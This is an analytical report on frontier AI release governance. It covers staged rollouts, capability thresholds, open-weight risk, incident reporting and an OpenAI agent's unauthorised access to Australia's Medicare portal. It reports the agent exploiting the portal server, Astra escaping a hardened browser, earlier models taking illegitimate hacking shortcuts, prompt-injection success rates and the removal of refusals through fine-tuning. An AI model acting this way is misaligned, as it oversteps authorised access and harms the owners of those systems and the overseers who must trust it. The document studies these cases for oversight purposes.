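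The list for advanced models released openly omits limited trials, which is odd, because a provider that cannot recall its weights has more reason than others to try the model on a small group first. Partnership on AI corrects this in its November 2024 checklist for open models, which suggests that providers offer the model through an API first, watch for new harms, and publish the weights later. The checklist also replaces the numbered guidelines with 15 measures, divided among providers, companies that adapt models, hosting services and application developers. The organisation says public comments had highlighted the need to examine these roles, so the comment period visibly affected the guidance.

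Providers of open models may be unable to meet one baseline practice on the 2023 list, which is to build in safety features that users cannot easily remove. In the later checklist, Partnership on AI concedes that research on such features is at an early stage and that people can modify a model after release. Licences that ban harmful uses are hard to enforce and may push users towards models with fewer restrictions, including less safe ones.

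Partnership on AI advises providers considering open release of a frontier model to "initially err towards staged rollouts and restricted access". It says open release may become viable later, once practices mature and "if adequate safeguards are demonstrated". The guidance doesn't ban open release, and it doesn't explain what would count as adequate or who would have to be convinced. It also gives a provider that wants to publish weights a reason to call its model advanced rather than frontier, since providers of advanced models get a list of 19 things to do instead of the advice to wait. Because "frontier" is a relative term, a model moves into the advanced category as rivals catch up, even if no one has demonstrated any safeguards.

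### Two proposals from 2022

Who should decide on a release was already an open question before this guidance. In June 2022 the developers Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs published *Best Practices for Deploying Language Models*. They asked providers to prohibit misuse through terms of use and enforcement, to reduce unintentional harm through evaluation and documentation, and to work with people outside the company. Much of this reappears in guidelines 6, 10 and 11. The text suited companies that sold access through an API, as these three did, and left each release decision to the developer.

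A month earlier, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford University had proposed a new review board in *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms for the Release of Foundation Models*. The board would consider researchers' requests for access to a model and weigh the value of the research against the risks. Over time, its decisions could build up something like case law, which a checklist can't do. The board would only advise, and the developer could ignore it when making the final decision on each request. But the board's independent opinion would still put more pressure on the developer than anything in the 2023 guidance does.

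### Capability thresholds

Some companies have since adopted their own rules for when not to proceed with a model. These rules are if-then commitments. If tests show that a model has a certain dangerous capability, the company must have certain safeguards in place before proceeding. OpenAI's version, the Preparedness Framework, covers cybersecurity, biological and chemical weapons, and AI that can improve itself, and uses two levels, High and Critical.

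In OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a broad goal. Either condition triggers stronger safeguards during development as well as before release.

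GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at this level. It scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks on known flaws, but OpenAI worried that the answers might have been in the training data, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In a separate expert-led assessment, it broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer running it.

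Applying OpenAI's biological thresholds still requires judgement. OpenAI rates a model High if it can give novices meaningful help with a known severe threat, and Critical if it can help an expert create a highly dangerous new one. It cannot test either ability directly in a few weeks, so it uses proxies. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra scores about 56% on questions about virology experiments, above a threshold of 31% based on human experts. On open-ended questions about laboratory protocols, it scores 41%, below the 54% threshold. On a third test, it scores 63%, below the 80% threshold, but the score rises to 90% when refusals are counted as correct answers. OpenAI counts them because a refusal may hide knowledge that a jailbreak could extract. It treated Astra as High as a precaution.

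That is a cautious reading of the evidence, and it shows an advantage over Partnership on AI's categories. A "High" rating leads to specific safeguards, and outsiders can see which scores supported it. But OpenAI wrote the thresholds, picked most of the tests, and decided that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. It also replaced two of its three tests for the Critical biological level. It had reasons for the change, but a company that can replace its own tests has more freedom than one that must pass tests set by someone else.

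Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish safety frameworks too. Each company defines its own levels, so one company's rating of a model is a poor guide to how another would have rated it. The frameworks are also narrower than Partnership on AI's guidance. OpenAI's tracks severe harm in three areas, whereas the guidance also covers human rights, jobs and data workers' pay. A company could fully meet its own framework without considering most of those issues.

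### GPT-6 Astra's staged rollout

Astra is a frontier model with restricted access, so all 22 guidelines would apply to it. OpenAI didn't claim to follow them, but readers can use its documents to check how closely a leading developer's practice matches the first eleven.

OpenAI first released Astra internally to its researchers, who used it under restrictions. They had to run "blocking" alignment evaluations, which test whether the model stays within its instructions, before more staff could use it as a coding agent. OpenAI also encrypted its saved copies of the model and monitored every use in which Astra could operate software tools. Work that didn't comply with these requirements had to stop until it did.

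Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (3 September 2026) that a limited set of organisations in OpenAI's Daybreak Access programme would get GPT-6 Astra first. Paying ChatGPT customers and API developers would follow "in the coming days". Access for advanced cybersecurity work would widen more slowly, starting with a small group of testers and then reaching defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

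The table marks a step as "publicly evidenced" if OpenAI published results or details that others can examine, and as "claimed only" if OpenAI only said it had done the work.

| Guideline | Mark | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Risk scanning | Publicly evidenced | New tests of whether agents contact other agents without permission |
| 2. Limited trials | Publicly evidenced for the stages; claimed only for the lessons | Announced order of access; OpenAI says internal use shaped the safeguards |
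| 3. Security | Claimed only | Encryption, access controls and isolation, described without test results |
| 4. Plan before development | Absent from *Path to Astra* | The system card came out at launch, too late to serve as a plan |
| 5. Oversight structures | Publicly evidenced for the threshold; claimed only for its use | Written threshold; *Path to Astra* names no person or body that approved the release |
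| 6. Internal evaluation | Publicly evidenced | Scores on many tests, with comparisons to earlier models |
| 7. Outside evaluation | Publicly evidenced | Results from a British government institute and a testing company, as OpenAI reports them |
| 8. Red-teaming | Publicly evidenced | Success rates for automated attacks |
| 9. Public reporting | Publicly evidenced for tests; absent for most ingredients | The section on training gives no model size, architecture or computing power |
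| 10. Documentation | Publicly evidenced in part | Advance warning that the monitor may stop developers' tasks |
| 11. Safeguards | Publicly evidenced for refusals; claimed only for the full system | Jailbreak results; OpenAI's belief that the safeguards suffice |

The evidence is strongest where OpenAI could run a test and report a score. In one experiment, it gave models extremely hard hacking problems with an illegitimate shortcut within reach. Its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, made a substantial attempt to exploit the shortcut in 55% of cases, while Astra never did. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, planted malicious instructions in material the models had to read. With up to 15 attempts per scenario, attackers succeeded an estimated 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27% against Sol.

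These are large improvements, but over a model that had already taken part in a real break-in, so the comparison makes Astra look somewhat better than it should. Six days after launch, OpenAI expanded the system card to explain that zero failures in a test do not prove that Astra is reliable elsewhere. On 22 September it corrected health scores that a misconfigured test had distorted. OpenAI deserves credit for both changes, though people who relied on the card in the first days had a less accurate version.

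The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, examined how easily a monitor could follow Astra's reasoning. It had limited time and could not complete its tests of Astra working as an agent, where monitoring matters most. OpenAI released the model anyway. Guideline 7 calls for "sufficient" time, and the institute's own account of its limits makes it hard to argue that it had enough. A government evaluator that has a deadline and cannot delay the launch can do little more than report that its work is unfinished.

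The public stages also deserve some scepticism. GPT-2's stages took nine months, whereas Astra was due to go from selected organisations to paying customers within days. *Path to Astra* lists no finding that would have stopped paying customers from getting access. A few days is enough to catch an obvious fault, but hardly enough to discover how people misuse a product. The slower track for cybersecurity is closer to a real staged release, although OpenAI set no public conditions for widening access there either.

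The serious delay came earlier, when OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, held back a large training run until 28 August, and postponed parts of Astra's development and release while it improved the protections. OpenAI accepted these delays for the sake of safety, which no developer has visibly done because of Partnership on AI's guidance. It is harder to tell how much the threshold contributed, because the break-in had just embarrassed the company, which might have slowed down without any written rule.

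Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might also interrupt users' legitimate tasks, even ones unrelated to security. ChatGPT users may be able to review a flagged action, but a flagged task sent through the API stops. Companies that build products on the model therefore have a commercial reason to want looser safeguards, and OpenAI has said it will keep adjusting them to reduce needless interruptions.

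### The marginal risk test for open weights

Most of Astra's protections depend on restricted access, so an open-weight release would remove them. Whether that makes an open release too dangerous depends on the alternative it is compared with.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) argued that the harm people could do with an open model should be compared with the harm they can already do without it. The paper called the difference the marginal risk. To assess it, an analyst describes a specific threat, then works out how serious it is without the open model and how well existing defences cope. The analyst then looks for evidence that the open model makes the threat worse and asks how easily society could defend itself against the added risk. The analyst also has to state the assumptions and uncertainties.

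In phishing, criminals send emails that trick people into revealing passwords. An open model can write such emails, but so can a person or a closed chatbot, and spam filters work against emails from all three. The marginal risk may be small even though the model can clearly be misused, so a list of harmful things a model can do is a poor argument against publishing it. When Kapoor and colleagues applied the marginal-risk test to existing research on cyberattacks, biological weapons and other threats, they found most of it too incomplete to establish how much risk open models added.

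That finding doesn't settle who should bear the burden of proof. If critics must show added harm before a developer holds back, weak evidence favours release. Partnership on AI instead advises providers of frontier models to demonstrate safeguards first. The first approach is normal in most areas of technology and protects useful products from speculative fears. For model weights, the second is better justified, because a developer that turns out to be wrong cannot take them back.

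Partnership on AI uses marginal reasoning in the 2024 checklist for open models. It judges that an underlying model's openness probably adds little to the risk of toxic or biased output in products built on it. That seems right, because a careless company can build a bad chatbot just as easily on a closed model. The harder cases involve attackers who want the weights precisely because no provider monitors how they are used.

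The main objection to the test is that small increases in risk accumulate. If each new open model makes some attack 10% more likely to succeed than the one before, every release passes because 10% is a small increase, but after ten releases the attack is about 2.6 times as likely to succeed. Each developer could still truthfully say that its own model added little to the risk left by its predecessor. A rival's reckless release makes the problem worse because it raises the existing risk, so the next release looks harmless by comparison.

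Supporters of the test can answer that it accounts for defences, which improve between releases as software makers fix flaws and filters get better. The disagreement is about whether defences improve as fast as models do, and OpenAI's cyber ratings give some recent evidence. OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026, and on 1 September it announced that Astra was Critical. An open model with Astra's abilities would seem to add much more risk against a February baseline than against one from after September, when some attackers might already have found ways to misuse Astra itself. Seven months is also a short time for hospitals or water companies to replace vulnerable software.

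Astra's results also suggest how much protection would remain if its weights were released. In OpenAI's tests, the model refused 91.5% of jailbreak attempts aimed at cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This refusal behaviour is in the weights, but anyone who downloads them can try to train it away. The classifiers that block harmful requests, the stricter limits on suspicious accounts and the monitor that stops unauthorised actions all depend on OpenAI's servers. An open release would therefore leave the public relying on the model's own refusals, which failed in 8.5% of these attempts even without tampering.

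None of these figures measures marginal risk, which would require comparing what attackers achieve with the open model and with the tools they already have. The nearest equivalent in biology is a laboratory study of whether novices do better with a model's help, and OpenAI says more of these studies could change its view that Astra belongs at the High level. Such studies take much longer than testing a model against an expert's score, so a developer under pressure to launch will usually have only the test result. A fixed baseline, such as the tools available on a particular date, would at least stop the comparison from changing with every release, but developers would have to agree on the date and on how much total added risk to accept.

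## Reducing harm after release

Testing before launch can't catch every harm, because some appear only once many people use a model. Partnership on AI recommends, in guidelines 12 to 15 of its 2023 guidance, that providers monitor how people use their models, report incidents, publish data on usage and rule-breaking, and restrict or retire a model if the harm is bad enough. A provider that restricts a model has to keep monitoring it to find out whether the restriction worked.

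The loop depends on the provider's control of the model, and the provider gives up most of that control when it publishes the weights. The guidelines also begin at release, so they don't cover models still in development. In June 2026 an OpenAI model at that stage got into non-public files on an Australian government website, and the government heard about it only in September.

### From monitoring to withdrawal

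Partnership on AI doesn't specify who in a company should make each decision. The table lists who is most likely to make each one and how each step is most likely to fail.

| Step | Input | Who decides | Output | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor use (guideline 12) | Logs, complaints, outside research | Monitoring staff | A problem to investigate | Nobody examines the relevant logs |
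| Report incidents (13) | A suspected or confirmed incident | Security staff and lawyers | A notice to regulators and partners | The notice comes late or goes to the wrong person |
| Publish usage and violation data (15) | Counts from monitoring and enforcement | Policy staff and executives | A regular public report | The company publishes little, or counts in its own way |
| Restrict, suspend or retire the model (14) | Evidence of harm, and criteria written in advance | Executives | Narrower access, or none | The company waits because customers depend on the model |

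A provider that follows guideline 12 watches for poor performance, unfairness, misuse and unintended uses, as well as risks from combining its model with others. The combined risks are harder to detect because a customer may pass the model's output to a competitor's model, and the first provider then sees only its own model's part of the work. The guideline sets no minimum for how much activity a provider must examine or how soon, so a company could keep complete logs and read almost none of them.

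Under guideline 13, the provider sets up secure channels for outsiders and staff to report problems. It also notifies regulators and partners of critical incidents "according to established criteria". Partnership on AI noted that practice was still emerging, so in effect each provider decides what counts as critical.

Guideline 15 is the weakest of the four because a provider can meet its baseline for years without publishing any figures. The baseline practice is to take part in efforts to agree on a standard for transparency reporting, and publishing reports is only a recommended extra.

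Under Guideline 14, a provider can restrict a model to fewer uses, suspend all use while it fixes a problem, or retire the model for good. The provider should write the criteria for these steps in advance, which is sensible because executives deciding in the middle of a crisis will also be thinking about contracts and revenue. But Partnership on AI suggests no criteria, and nobody outside the company can invoke the ones the provider writes. Partnership on AI also recommends that providers keep monitoring retired models, partly because somebody could still steal the weights.

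### The data that providers prefer to keep

Outsiders need information from providers to judge whether these measures work. Partnership on AI asks providers for aggregate usage figures, data on violations of their rules, and anonymised incident reports for shared databases. Its work in 2025 and 2026 on documenting the effects of foundation models, which included the study of 13 providers, also covers user feedback and research into effects on society.

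Partnership on AI acknowledges that privacy and security may limit what a provider can share. Privacy is a strong reason not to publish people's conversations, but a weak reason to withhold the number of accounts a provider closed for fraud. Security is a better reason to delay publishing the details of a successful attack than to withhold them permanently, because they are most useful to other attackers before the provider has fixed the weakness.

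Providers also have commercial reasons not to publish, which they are less likely to mention. Usage figures show competitors which products people want, and regulators or lawyers could use a record of violations against the provider. A careful provider may also look worse than a careless one. If two providers each have 1,000 serious violations a month, and one finds 800 while the other finds 100, the more careful provider will report eight times as many. This problem is the best argument for guideline 15, under which providers first agree on how to count, but it does not justify leaving publication optional after they have agreed.

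### What the provider loses with open weights

A provider that hosts its model can act on what it learns about harm after release. If the model's weights are published, other organisations can take some of those actions, but no one can take the rest.

| Power | Model on the provider's servers | Open weights |
|---|---|---|
| See how people use it | The provider has the logs | Online services see activity on their own servers; nobody sees a model on a private computer |
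| Filter requests and answers | The provider does it | Application developers can do it in their products; a private user can remove the filter |
| Suspend a user | The provider closes the account | A hosting service can ban an uploader but has little hold over people who only download |
| Patch a fault | The provider updates the model for everyone | The provider publishes a new version; people can keep the old one |
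| Withdraw the model | The provider switches it off | Hosting services can delete their copies; all other copies keep working |

How much this matters depends partly on how many people run models themselves. Partnership on AI points out that that number is unclear, because running a large model takes hardware and skill, and many people may prefer an online service. If most do, the companies that run those services can still monitor most use. But people who want to do harm have the strongest reason to avoid such services, so harmful use probably goes unmonitored more often than use in general.

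### Who does what in the open value chain

On 11 July 2024 Partnership on AI published two pieces on the value chain, the series of organisations between a model and the people it affects. Its checklist for open models, published that November, identifies nine groups. Cloud companies supply computing power, data providers supply training material, and model providers train the model and publish the weights. Adapters change the model for a particular purpose, hosting services such as Hugging Face make it available, and application developers build products on it. Distribution platforms, such as app stores and social networks, spread the products and what people make with them. The remaining groups are users and the firms that evaluate models.

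The checklist sorts its 15 measures by whether they prevent, detect or respond to harm.

| Purpose | Measures | Main responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent (10 measures) | Filter training data, test for misuse, publish guidance and licences, release in stages, mark AI-made content, moderate hosted models, and others | Model providers for eight; hosting services for one; adapters and application developers for one |
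| Detect (2) | Monitor use; open channels for reporting incidents | Model providers and application developers for both; hosting services for the channels |
| Respond (3) | Penalise rule-breakers; stop hosting or supporting a model; publish reports | Hosting services for all three; model providers and application developers for two each |

The model provider is therefore responsible for most of the work, which comes before release. That makes sense because the provider can't change every copy afterward, but it also means that few remedies remain if prevention fails. Adapters are mainly responsible for only one of the 15 measures, although they can train away a model's refusals. Cloud companies, data providers, distribution platforms, evaluation firms and users aren't mainly responsible for any.

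Partnership on AI openly discusses practical difficulties, but says less about companies' incentives. It suggests that providers watch public forums and social media for signs of misuse, which costs money even when a provider earns nothing from the copies people run. A hosting service attracts developers by making it easy to upload models, so reviewing each model before upload would annoy the developers it needs. Reviews might also make the service a publisher rather than a neutral platform, with more responsibility for what it hosts.

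Licences that prohibit harmful use have a similar problem. Typically only the rights holder or its agent can enforce one, and Partnership on AI says someone may need to find a way to fund enforcement. The person harmed by a misused model has the strongest motive to sue but usually doesn't hold the rights. A voluntary checklist also gives an adapter who sets out to build an unrestricted model no reason to stop.

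### A fake sexual image passes through the chain

Non-consensual intimate imagery includes fake nude pictures of real people. Partnership on AI's checklist covers sexual images of children in some detail and advises providers to filter out explicit material, but it doesn't mention intimate images of adults by name. For example, a man might want a fake nude picture of a colleague and have access to an open image model.

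The model provider had the first chance to prevent this, by removing sexual images from the training data. A model trained on few of them will probably be bad at producing them. Partnership on AI also suggests keeping pictures of children separate from adult sexual content, to make it harder for a model to combine the two. Separation does less to protect adults, because they appear in both the ordinary photographs and the sexual ones. To protect them, the provider would have to leave out all the sexual material, and filters on a large dataset would still miss some.

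An adapter can then restore the missing ability by training the model on sexual images. The provider could have anticipated this, since the checklist suggests training a model to behave as badly as possible before release to see how harmful it becomes. A bad result would be a reason to keep the weights private, but the provider could publish them anyway.

Next, the adapter uploads the new model to a hosting service. The service can delete the model, hide it from search results or ban the adapter, and a single deletion may stop many people from finding it. But the service has to notice the model first, and reviewing the documentation won't help much if the adapter describes the model as a tool for artists.

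An application developer may use the model to build an app that turns photographs of people into fake nudes. People could already make such pictures with photo-editing software, which lowers the marginal risk, but the app removes the need for skill. The developer can see every photograph sent to its servers and could block all such requests, but a developer that sells fake nudes would lose income by doing so.

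App stores can remove the app, and social networks can remove the image. For the colleague, this may matter more than anything the provider did, because the damage grows as more people see the image. Yet the checklist assigns these platforms no measures. The colleague isn't in the value chain either, unless she uses the model. She can report the image through a provider's incident channel only if she knows which model produced it.

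Marking a model's output can help reduce harm after release. The checklist covers watermarks, which are hidden signals in an image, and fingerprints, which identify the model. Both are more promising for images than for text, though determined users can often remove them. Labeling a picture as artificial does not make it less humiliating, and a mark that survives would identify the software but not the person who used it.

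With a hosted model, the same man would have to get past a filter and risk losing his account. One company would have both the evidence and the means to stop him. Restricted release therefore has an advantage for this kind of harm, provided the company wants to stop him.

### Catching an agent before it acts

An AI agent uses software tools to carry out tasks, often over many steps, and can do damage while its user is doing something else. Someone who reviews its logs weekly might learn what caused the damage, but too late to prevent it.

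Partnership on AI proposed in 2025 that the effort put into detecting an agent's failures as they happen should depend on the stakes, whether anyone can reverse the agent's actions, and what its tools and access allow it to do. An agent that drafts emails for a person to approve needs less monitoring than one that pays invoices.

To stop an agent in time, a monitor has to detect a failure from its first steps. Looking for a way around a refusal is an obvious sign, but agents also run into broken links and missing pages all day, and users often want them to try another route. A sensitive monitor will therefore interrupt a lot of legitimate work, the problem OpenAI warned of with Astra, while a less sensitive one may miss a break-in because it looks like ordinary persistence.

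### An OpenAI agent reaches the Medicare portal

In June 2026 OpenAI gave an agent an internal test that involved finding information about public spending on medicine in Australia. The best account of what followed is *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages. It was published in Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, a body for technology workers.

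The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to the statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance programme. Without an account or password, it got the portal's server to follow its instructions, read parts of internal files and settings, and created a small test file. This was between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in San Francisco.

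The damage was small. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, the portal holds no private data on individuals, and the agent saw aggregate statistics and internal file names. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, calling the impact "relatively minor". Still, Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that the incident could be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

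OpenAI had the records of the agent's actions but did not notice the access for weeks. It found the case during a review it started after the Hugging Face break-in in July, which also involved an unreleased model. The review covered 50 petabytes of data, and AI flagged material for people to examine, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*. By 12 August, 54 days after the access, OpenAI's security team had documented the incident.

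OpenAI took another 29 days to tell anyone in the Australian government. It told ITPro that it spent that time "validating and investigating the facts". On 10 September it emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public. Staff checked that mailbox once a day. The email offered a briefing and supporting evidence and, as far as anyone has shown, accurately described what the model had done.

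Services Australia then added its own delays. Information Age reports that staff saw the email after about a day and a half, confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening, 88 days after the agent got in. They rated the impact as low. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the incident on 19 September, after an adviser to the responsible minister asked whether anyone had told the institute. She suggested telling the institute early the next week, "as we will get asked when they were advised".

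The government had also failed to detect the access itself. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would look into why, according to Cyprus Mail. His complaint about OpenAI's delay was justified, but even in June the email alone would not have closed the portal, since the agency took almost six days to act on it.

OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologised for the access and the company's handling of it. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, repeated the apology at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reported him as saying that OpenAI had learned it was "better to inform, even with partial information". The company was extending its review back to November 2025, and promised immediate notices, regular updates and more monitoring while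 it trains new models.

### What an incident report needs

Companies already share some warnings with each other, and members of the Frontier Model Forum have an agreement to do so. An industry-wide reporting system would also have to reach governments and the organisations that an AI system has harmed. Its designers would have to decide what counts as an incident, how quickly a company must report it, who receives the report, and what protection the company or employee who reports it gets.

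A definition based on leaked personal data would have missed the Medicare case because, as far as OpenAI could tell, the agent reached no patient records. A review of the case commissioned by Australia's government made 18 recommendations. *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Piper Alderman, says they include considering mandatory, time-bound reports of cyber incidents involving agents and of misaligned behaviour, in which a system acts against its developer's intentions. The review also called for protections for people and companies that report near misses. The agent's failed attempt at the Institute of Health and Welfare would be a near miss.

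Reporting rules could require too much. OpenAI's retrospective review covered billions of test and training runs, and a regulator that received every odd result would soon stop reading the reports. One workable rule would require companies to file an individual report whenever a system takes an unauthorised action against somebody else's computers, however small the damage, and allow them to report near misses in batches.

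Deadlines have proved harder to agree on. Singapore's coordinating minister for national security, K. Shanmugam, said in October that his country and others had asked the major AI companies to share details of incidents immediately. OpenAI's Chris Lehane replied that the company alerts the affected organisation as soon as it is confident an incident has happened, but he did not commit to a timeline, The Straits Times reported. Such a policy would not have prevented the August delay, because OpenAI could still take a month to become confident.

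Lehane made the reasonable point that some governments ask for a deep analysis before they hear from the company, while others want to know at once. A company could satisfy both by sending a brief notice within a fixed number of hours of the first credible sign of a problem, and a full account later. The first notice would sometimes be wrong, but for the owner of a vulnerable server, an unnecessary check does much less harm than another month of exposure.

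OpenAI does seem to have set itself deadlines for telling the public about incidents. In a September email that Information Age quotes, a ministerial staffer cited news reports that OpenAI would publish incidents within six business days if they were "ready for disclosure" and within 12 if they needed minor investigation. OpenAI would presumably decide when an incident was ready, so these deadlines have the same weakness.

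Who is told matters almost as much as the deadline. The affected organisation should hear first because it can fix the flaw, and publishing the details before then would help other attackers. Lehane compared the norms he wanted to those for software vulnerabilities, where the person who finds a flaw tells the software's maker. But OpenAI's model had also used the flaw it found. The email reporting it described a "security vulnerability" and went to a mailbox for vulnerabilities, and the agency handled the matter as a vulnerability. A separate national contact for AI incidents could have recognised sooner that a foreign company's agent had entered a government system.

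Other developers also need to learn from the case, though they can usually wait until the affected organisation has fixed the flaw. Partnership on AI suggests contributing anonymised data to shared collections such as the AI Incident Database, which could show whether agents from several companies fail in the same way. However, organisations can keep incidents secret for longer than necessary. Three days after the portal went offline, the chief information security officer at Services Australia wrote that he would ask OpenAI to agree to publish nothing without mutual consent. Staff were still checking logs and repairing code, which justified some caution, but officials also asked in emails that day whether OpenAI would announce the incident.

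Partnership on AI suggests whistleblower policies to protect staff who report problems inside a company. The Australian review recommended exploring "limited use" protections for companies, which would restrict how the government can use information from a company's report in enforcement action against it. Supporters can fairly argue that a company facing punishment will consult its lawyers before its engineers, which takes time. But a company could also report serious misconduct to shield it from enforcement. A narrow protection would cover the contents of a prompt report and still allow the government to prosecute with evidence it found elsewhere.

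The review also recommended considering a "failure to prevent" offence. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, a company would commit the offence if its model caused harm that it had not taken reasonable steps to prevent. This would give companies a reason to take more care, but also a reason not to disclose harm once it had happened, so protection for early reports will matter more if Australia adopts the offence. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations, but its announcement of new safety laws did not mention limited-use protection, as Piper Alderman noted.

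### Rules for models that nobody has released

The Medicare agent ran on a prototype still in training, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). It lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Guidelines 12 to 15 did not apply because nobody outside OpenAI had access to it, and Partnership on AI's list for closed development omits those guidelines.

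For an agent with internet access, such rules should start before release, when the developer first lets the model act on systems the developer doesn't own. Small experiments on an isolated computer could then still be run without paperwork.

Developers have fewer excuses for weak monitoring before release than after it. Before release, they have no customers' conversations to protect, they control every copy of the model unless somebody steals one, and they can stop a run without breaking a contract. Monitoring is still difficult because people cannot read billions of runs and have to rely on automated monitors that make mistakes. Interrupting runs would also slow research, which matters to a company racing its competitors. But a company that cannot monitor its agents on the open internet can give them an offline copy of the websites they need, though this makes the runs somewhat less realistic.

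Australia's proposed law would fill part of this gap. Under the plan of 10 November, as summarised by Piper Alderman, frontier AI companies would have to maintain security controls "across all stages of development and deployment". They would also have to manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, quickly notify the government of incidents, publish safety frameworks and respond to updated standards. A new regulator could impose significant penalties. Guideline 13 contains a similar duty to notify, but the provider decides which incidents are critical and faces no penalty for misjudging them.

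The plan is still a policy announcement. The government expects to introduce the legislation in 2027, but it has not given a start date or defined "frontier AI company", "incident" or "rapidly". The duties would apply to companies that want to operate in Australia, so the government would have less influence over a firm that doesn't want Australian customers, even though that firm's agents could reach the same websites.

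Existing criminal law has not been tested on the case. The Australian Federal Police said in November that it had received no formal report of a crime, had opened no criminal investigation and saw no need for further action at that stage, Information Age reported. The government has withheld the full text of its review, and Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons. Outsiders can therefore read the recommendations but not all the evidence behind them.

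Australia's AI Safety Institute would carry out the independent evaluations. The Australian Computer Society, which has an interest in the matter because it represents technology workers, asked where the qualified people would come from. The question is still a practical one, since Britain's institute ran out of time to finish testing Astra as an agent, and Australia's opened only in early 2026.

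## Standards bodies run by the developers themselves

The companies that train frontier models have more computing power and more staff who understand the systems than government institutes such as Britain's and Australia's. They also have secrets they can't safely discuss in front of journalists, campaigners and smaller competitors, such as a jailbreak that works on every chatbot. This is the main argument for a body that admits only leading developers. Its members can share dangerous details, and a handful of firms can agree on a text sooner than the 150 or more partners of Partnership on AI.

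The disadvantage is that outsiders see only what the members publish. If a few companies agree on a danger threshold among themselves, someone who would have wanted a lower one may never learn that they discussed it. Partnership on AI at least asked the public to comment on its 2023 draft.

Leading developers already have one such body, the Frontier Model Forum. Three of them are planning another, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

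### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. According to the Forum's *Our mission*, representatives of the member firms make up its board, and the firms' fees fund its work. US tax law treats it as a trade association, whereas Partnership on AI is a charity. In the Forum's founding plan, *Our purpose*, the companies promised an advisory board of people from varied backgrounds. The companies would arrange the charter, governance and funding themselves, so outsiders could at most advise.

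The Forum has put more than $10 million into security research and evaluations, according to the *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), which the Forum's executive director gave to a US House subcommittee in June. That is only slightly more than Partnership on AI's revenue for 2024 alone, although the Forum's members include some of the richest companies in the world.

The Frontier Model Forum's published guidance is more technical than Partnership on AI's. In early 2025 it issued briefs on thresholds in companies' safety frameworks and on how to report tests of biological risk. In 2026 it published a report on advanced cyber risks and, in June, a brief on the security of AI agents. The brief separates the model from the software around it, the environment it runs in and the tools it can use. Models fail in ways that are hard to predict, so Meserole recommended fixed limits on the environment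 and tools to contain the damage.

Meserole also suggested that, in riskier uses, no single agent that can read private data and take in untrusted material should also be able to send messages outside. An agent with all three abilities could read a malicious instruction on a web page and then leak the data. This advice is specific enough for engineers to follow, and auditors could check whether they had. Meserole acknowledged that tighter limits make agents less useful.

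Members can still ignore the advice. OpenAI's agent got into the Medicare portal 15 days after the brief came out. That was too soon for the brief to have changed how the company trains its models, but the Forum could not have forced OpenAI to follow it even with more time.

### What the members share with each other

The Forum's main achievement is an agreement that all its members had signed by March 2025. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes what it covers:

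| Category | Examples | Why another developer would want to know |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Jailbreaks; corrupted training data | The same trick may work on its own model |
| Threats | Likely attackers and their methods | The same attacker may try it next |
| Capabilities of concern | Help with weapons or cyberattacks; an ability to act autonomously | Its own next model may develop the same ability |

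The third category is the most relevant to release decisions and probably the hardest to share. A company that warns its rivals about a dangerous new ability also tells them how far its research has got.

Before the agreement, the Forum tested the idea with material members were publishing anyway. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI reported on people misusing its models, the Forum helped notify researchers at the other firms.

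The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reported that members had shared the kinds of information the agreement covers, including collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. They had also used the agreement to prepare guidance and test data on dual-use prompts, which could come from either a legitimate researcher or an attacker. The Forum said this had helped members make their models safer, but it did not say how often they shared information or name a model that had changed. Some secrecy is reasonable, since publishing a working jailbreak would help attackers, but a yearly count of warnings sent and fixes made would reveal much less.

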